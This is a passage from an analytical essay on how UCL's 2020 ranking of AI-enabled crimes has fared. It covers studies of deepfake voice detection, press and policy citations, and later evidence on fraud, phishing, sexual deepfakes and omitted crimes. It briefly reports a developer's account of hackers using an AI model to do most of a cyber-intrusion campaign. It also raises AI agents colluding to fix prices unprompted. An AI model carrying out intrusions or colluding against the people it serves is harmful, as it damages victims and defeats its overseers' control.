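The gap in the last column matters most, because someone who called every voice fake would catch all the fakes without being able to tell them from real voices. The gap shrinks from the top of the table to the bottom, but only partly because the software improved. Lavan's team also removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings, including the human ones, and Mai's English-speaking listeners had named breathing as one of the cues they used. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, so a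 fake voice might be easier to detect in a real conversation than in a single sentence.

In a test closer to impersonation, Barrington's team also played pairs of clips to 304 other listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning AI. When one clip was a real speaker and the other was that speaker's clone, listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time. They seldom said this about two real people with similar voices. This is probably the most worrying result for the ranking's purposes. But the listeners had heard only a short sample of the real voice, and a parent listening to a child's voice might do better.

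Two smaller studies from 2026 are less informative than their headline results suggest. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used scripts from the openings of scam calls and found 37.5% accuracy, worse than guessing. But the study had only 22 participants, 16 clips and two human speakers, and its AI voices were generic rather than cloned. It also reports a d′ of about zero, which is hard to reconcile with 37.5% accuracy on equal numbers of real and fake clips.

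Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, trained 30 Mandarin speakers with 12 minutes of labelled human and cloned speech. The listeners became more likely to answer "AI", as Bray's participants had with faces, but not significantly better at telling the voices apart. That result narrowly missed statistical significance, so a small improvement is possible. After training, their brain activity differed between the two kinds of speech, which the researchers take as a sign that better training might work. The training involved only listening, without the practice and feedback that Gray's participants had.

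These experiments give little support for a public campaign that teaches people to spot deepfakes by eye or ear. Short training can help with particular flaws, but the flaws change with the software, and none of the experiments shows that ordinary people can become reliable detectors. Caldwell's team did not say that the change in behaviour had to be learning to spot fakes, though. A person who hangs up and rings back on a number they already have doesn't need to judge the voice. The experiments did not test whether people would do that under pressure from someone who sounds like their child.

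## How was the ranking received, and how has it held up?

The ranking got a good deal of press in August 2020, and most of the stories closely followed UCL's press release, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020). The release gave the right order for the top crimes, but it loosely described the delegates who had ranked them as "31 people with an expertise in AI". The delegates included people from retail, finance, the police and government. The Next Web, a technology news site, shortened the description to "31 AI experts" and wrote that they had ranked the crimes "by risk".

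AI experts would be well placed to judge whether a crime was technically feasible, but a detective or a retailer may know more about harm, profit and difficulty of prevention, which the delegates also rated. The groups only sorted the crimes relative to one another, although the word "risk" suggests that somebody had estimated probabilities.

Headline writers went further. The Independent's headline, *Deepfakes are the most dangerous crime of the future, researchers say*, doesn't mention AI, which makes deepfakes seem to outrank all future crimes, not just AI-enabled ones. ZDNet's *Evil AI* headline refers to the 20 most dangerous crimes that AI "will create", though the list includes fake reviews. Its "complete ranking" omits bias exploitation and so has only 19 entries. Biometric Update, a trade publication, said the researchers had ranked the crimes by harm, without mentioning the other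 three criteria, and suggested that biometrics might be the best protection.

UCL's release left out the researchers' warning that their scoring was only broadly indicative, but Greatrix called the results "necessarily speculative" in a Police Foundation article publicising the paper and its policy briefing. Greatrix worked in UCL's policy unit, so the article was the university's own account rather than an outside assessment.

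A few writers were more sceptical. The Next Web noted that few of the fears about deepfakes had come true so far. Jack Clark (2020), then policy director at OpenAI, wondered in *Import AI 210* whether better text generators had already dated the ratings. He thought delegates had rated some text-based crimes as fairly hard to achieve, but the two most obvious ones, tailored phishing and AI-authored fake news, both scored above average for achievability. Still, the ratings were 18 months old when the paper came out, and GPT-3, a much stronger text generator than the one in the news during the workshop, had appeared in the meantime.

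### Citations by police, politicians and criminologists

According to *Facing reality?* (2022), a report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, UCL had ranked deepfake technology as "one of the biggest threats faced by society today". But the delegates had compared deepfakes only with other AI-enabled crimes, and they had been considering the future rather than the present. Europol's footnote cites the press release, not the paper. iHLS's *Europol on to Next Challenge*, a trade news story, then attributed nearly the same words to UCL.

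Europol did not depend on the ranking, because it had held its own sessions with more than 80 law enforcement experts, who also named deepfakes as one of the most worrying trends. Their agreement gives the workshop's first choice some support, but the two groups met within a few years of each other and had probably read much of the same news.

Dean Russell, a Conservative MP, cited the ranking in a House of Commons debate on AI scams in January 2024 (Parallel Parliament, 2024). He described it, fairly accurately, as a list of "high concern" crimes. He then proposed labels for AI systems that pose as humans, detection software for phones, and codewords that families could use to check a caller's identity. The minister, Saqib Bhatti, responded mainly by describing two existing government measures, the Online Safety Act 2023 and a fraud strategy from May 2023.

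These citations show that people found the ranking useful for arguing that deepfakes are serious, but not that it changed policy. There seems to be no public evidence that it led to a law, police programme or budget. Ministers presented their ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes as a manifesto commitment, according to an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, a UK government case study from February 2026, describes official tests of detection software and doesn't mention the ranking, although a short web page might not list every influence.

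One reason may be that the 2019 workshop mainly produced a list of threats. Its organisers had deliberately left countermeasures out of its aims, so the ranking gave the National Crime Agency, which had taken part, no recommendations to accept or refuse. In 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, recommended that the agency set up a task force on AI crime. The agency promised to "closely examine" the institute's recommendations, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning*.

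Two recent criminology papers cite the ranking as background but give little weight to its order. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, uses it as an example of research on AI as a tool for offenders. Campedelli objects that such research is at least four years old and focuses on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, rather than on generative AI. The point about age is fair, but the description of its focus doesn't fit a ranking whose top crime depends on AI-generated faces and voices.

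Tong (2025), in *The New Actor*, cites the paper alongside other works for the idea that AI could itself become an offender. Caldwell's team discussed AI as a tool for human offenders, a target for them, or a pretext for fraud, but did not develop the idea that Tong credits to them.

### Impersonation and sexual deepfakes

The delegates were right that offenders would use deepfakes to pose as other people. Russell told the Commons about a Canadian couple who paid 21,000 Canadian dollars after hearing a voice they took for their son's, saying he was in jail and needed money for legal fees. This is very close to the workshop's example of a child asking elderly parents for money by video call, except that the fraudsters needed only a voice.

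Companies have lost far more. Europol describes a case in which criminals used fake audio of a chief executive to make an employee transfer $35 million. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, an account of a March 2025 British workshop, lists fraudulent bank transfers obtained through deepfake video among its real cases, some of which involved losses of tens of millions of pounds. The 2019 delegates may have been right that individuals are easier targets than institutions, but they seem to have underestimated how much one successful call to a company could bring in.

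Nobody knows how common these frauds are. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the government whip Lord Katz tells the House of Lords that digital identity theft is not a separate offence, but that laws such as the Fraud Act 2006 already cover it. That may be sensible law, but it means that fraud using a cloned voice can be counted together with fraud using a fake accent.

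Fraud totals don't help much either. Bhatti told the Commons in January 2024 that fraud was about 10% below its 2019 level, so any increase from deepfakes had been too small to raise the total. The Crime Survey for England and Wales has since recorded a sharp rise, to about 4.2 million incidents in the year to March 2025, but its headline estimate doesn't separate the frauds that involved AI.

Victims' accounts are also weak evidence. Russell quoted an Arizona mother who was certain that a supposed kidnapper had played her daughter's voice. People often can't tell a cloned voice from the real one, so a frightened parent might also mistake a sobbing stranger for a clone of their child. It's hard to establish that AI was involved unless someone records the call or the police find the software.

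The most striking official figure comes from the government's February 2026 case study, which puts the number of deepfakes shared in 2025 at around eight million, up from half a million in 2023. The case study gives no source, and an earlier government case study had used the same eight million as a projection for 2025, so the figure may never have been a count. It would also include jokes and advertisements, not just crimes.

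Much of the harm from deepfakes has been sexual, but the workshop's examples of impersonation did not include this kind of harm. The Independent's story on the ranking cited research from June 2020, which found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornographic and that nearly all of those showed women. Europol cites a count by the detection company Sensity, which found 85,047 deepfake videos on popular streaming sites in December 2020 and estimated that the number was doubling every six months. These counts cover only videos on the sites that researchers searched, and they don't measure the number of victims or offences.

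The UK has since made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. Science & Technology in Policing's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* reports that, in a survey of 1,700 people in England and Wales, about a quarter thought it was acceptable to view, share, create or sell these images, or felt neutral about it. The ranking's top entry therefore drew attention to the right technology, but a reader of the paper would have expected the victims to be defrauded parents and discredited politicians.

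### Phishing and cyberattacks

Tailored phishing has also grown, though perhaps not through the automated research and testing the workshop imagined. Tong summarises a 2024 FBI warning that is mostly about better presentation. Criminals were using AI to write more convincing messages and produce fake profiles and websites, and AI translation had removed many of the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to give foreign fraudsters away. In *AI and Serious Online Crime*, a report for the Turing Institute, Burton (2025) names phishing among the areas where the growth of AI-enabled crime is most evident, but judges that criminals' use of AI is still at an early stage.

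The evidence on phishing has the same weakness as the evidence on voice fraud. Either a person or a program could have written a fluent email, and a personal detail in it could have come from an automated search or from someone briefly looking through Facebook. A rating of high concern looks reasonable, but no reliable figure exists for the share of phishing that AI has written or tailored.

The medium rating for learning-based cyberattacks looks more doubtful. Delegates imagined AI probing many systems at once, then launching many attacks, each tailored to its target. They thought this would be harmful and profitable, but were less sure that offenders could do it. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and breached a few. The company estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the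 work.

That is one company's account of the misuse of its own product, and the hackers were apparently spies rather than thieves. A developer also can't see what people do with models that run on their own computers. Even so, the delegates' main reservation was that these attacks might not be feasible, and that doubt is now much harder to justify. A similar group would probably rate the attacks higher today.

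### Driverless vehicles and forgery

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, so the technology that worried delegates has arrived. There seems to be no publicly known case of anyone using one as a weapon. The public record is probably more complete for these attacks than for fraud, because a driverless attack on a crowd would make news worldwide, though the police might keep a foiled plot secret.

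Terrorists have had little need for driverless vehicles. *Algorithms and Terrorism*, a report by the UN bodies UNICRI and UNCCT, notes that terrorist organisations have tended to use simple weapons such as firearms, blades and ordinary vehicles. The man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 drove a rented pickup truck himself. An attacker who is willing to die or go to prison gains little from hijacking a driverless car instead.

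Some specialists still expect attacks. The European Conservative's *UN Warns of AI Use by Terrorists Creating New Threats* quotes William Allchorn, a researcher on policing and public protection, who considers the likelihood of coordinated attacks with hijacked or home-made autonomous vehicles "moderate to high" within five to ten years. This is another expert judgement, and the article includes no calculation to support it. The delegates' rating for achievability still looks too high for the first seven years, but it could yet prove right.

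Forgery came last partly because AI could do little in 2019. That reason largely no longer applies to digital works, because AI can now produce finished songs and pictures in a chosen style. In 2023 a fraudster sold collectors AI-generated tracks as unreleased recordings by the singer Frank Ocean. A leaked song, unlike a painting, doesn't have to get past an auction house, and the buyers may not want to ask where it came from.

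Individual cases like this one can't show how common AI forgery is, and the most successful forgeries go unnoticed. But forgery also scored low for harm, and a record collector's disappointment doesn't show that the score was wrong.

### What the list missed

The ranking's most serious omission is AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Burton names it, along with financial crime, phishing and romance scams, as an area where the growth of AI-enabled crime is particularly clear. The cases at the March 2025 workshop included offenders who had adapted image generators to produce this material, some making thousands of images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

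This is better evidence than there is for most of the ranked crimes, because the video is the offence and analysts can examine it. The count still depends on where they look, and it will become less reliable if they can no longer tell generated videos from filmed ones. But more thorough searching alone can't explain a rise from 13 to 3,440.

Delegates may have overlooked the subject because they worried most about crimes that could affect many people or society as a whole. The researchers noticed that crimes causing severe harm to a single person tended to get lower ratings. As with stalking, each offence usually harms one identifiable person, but the same software can produce images of thousands of people.

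Romance scams are a different kind of omission. According to the account of the 2025 workshop, fraudsters now use multilingual chatbots to keep up relationships with several victims at once. Delegates feared this sort of crime, since a conversation that once took up a fraudster's evening now takes almost no effort. But chatbots in 2019 could not have sustained a convincing courtship, and the nearest entry on the list, tailored phishing, involves getting someone to reveal a password or click on a link.

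The list also assumes a human offender. Campedelli argues that criminologists should study what happens when AI agents, programs that can plan and act by themselves, deal with one another. They might, for example, collude to raise prices without being told to. Researchers have produced behaviour like this in experiments, and there have been real scandals over pricing software. It's unclear who would be guilty in such a case, which makes it awkward to rank as a crime.

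Caldwell's team could fairly reply that their horizon of up to 15 years runs until 2034, and that they ranked crimes by concern rather than expected frequency. Bowers and Johnson, two of UCL's crime scientists, also warn that research on new technologies and crime will rarely have "hard data". These points are a good defence of the team's concern about driverless vehicles, because a crime can deserve attention for years before anyone commits it, and a rare attack can do more harm than many common frauds.

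It doesn't work as well for crimes that the workshop left out or rated low. A crime that is already causing serious harm halfway through the period can't turn out to be minor by 2034. The distinction between concern and frequency also doesn't explain the omission of child sexual abuse material, which would surely have scored high for harm. The omission of sexual offences was noticeable even at the time. King and colleagues had included them in 2019, and The Independent printed the 96% figure in the same article that announced the ranking.
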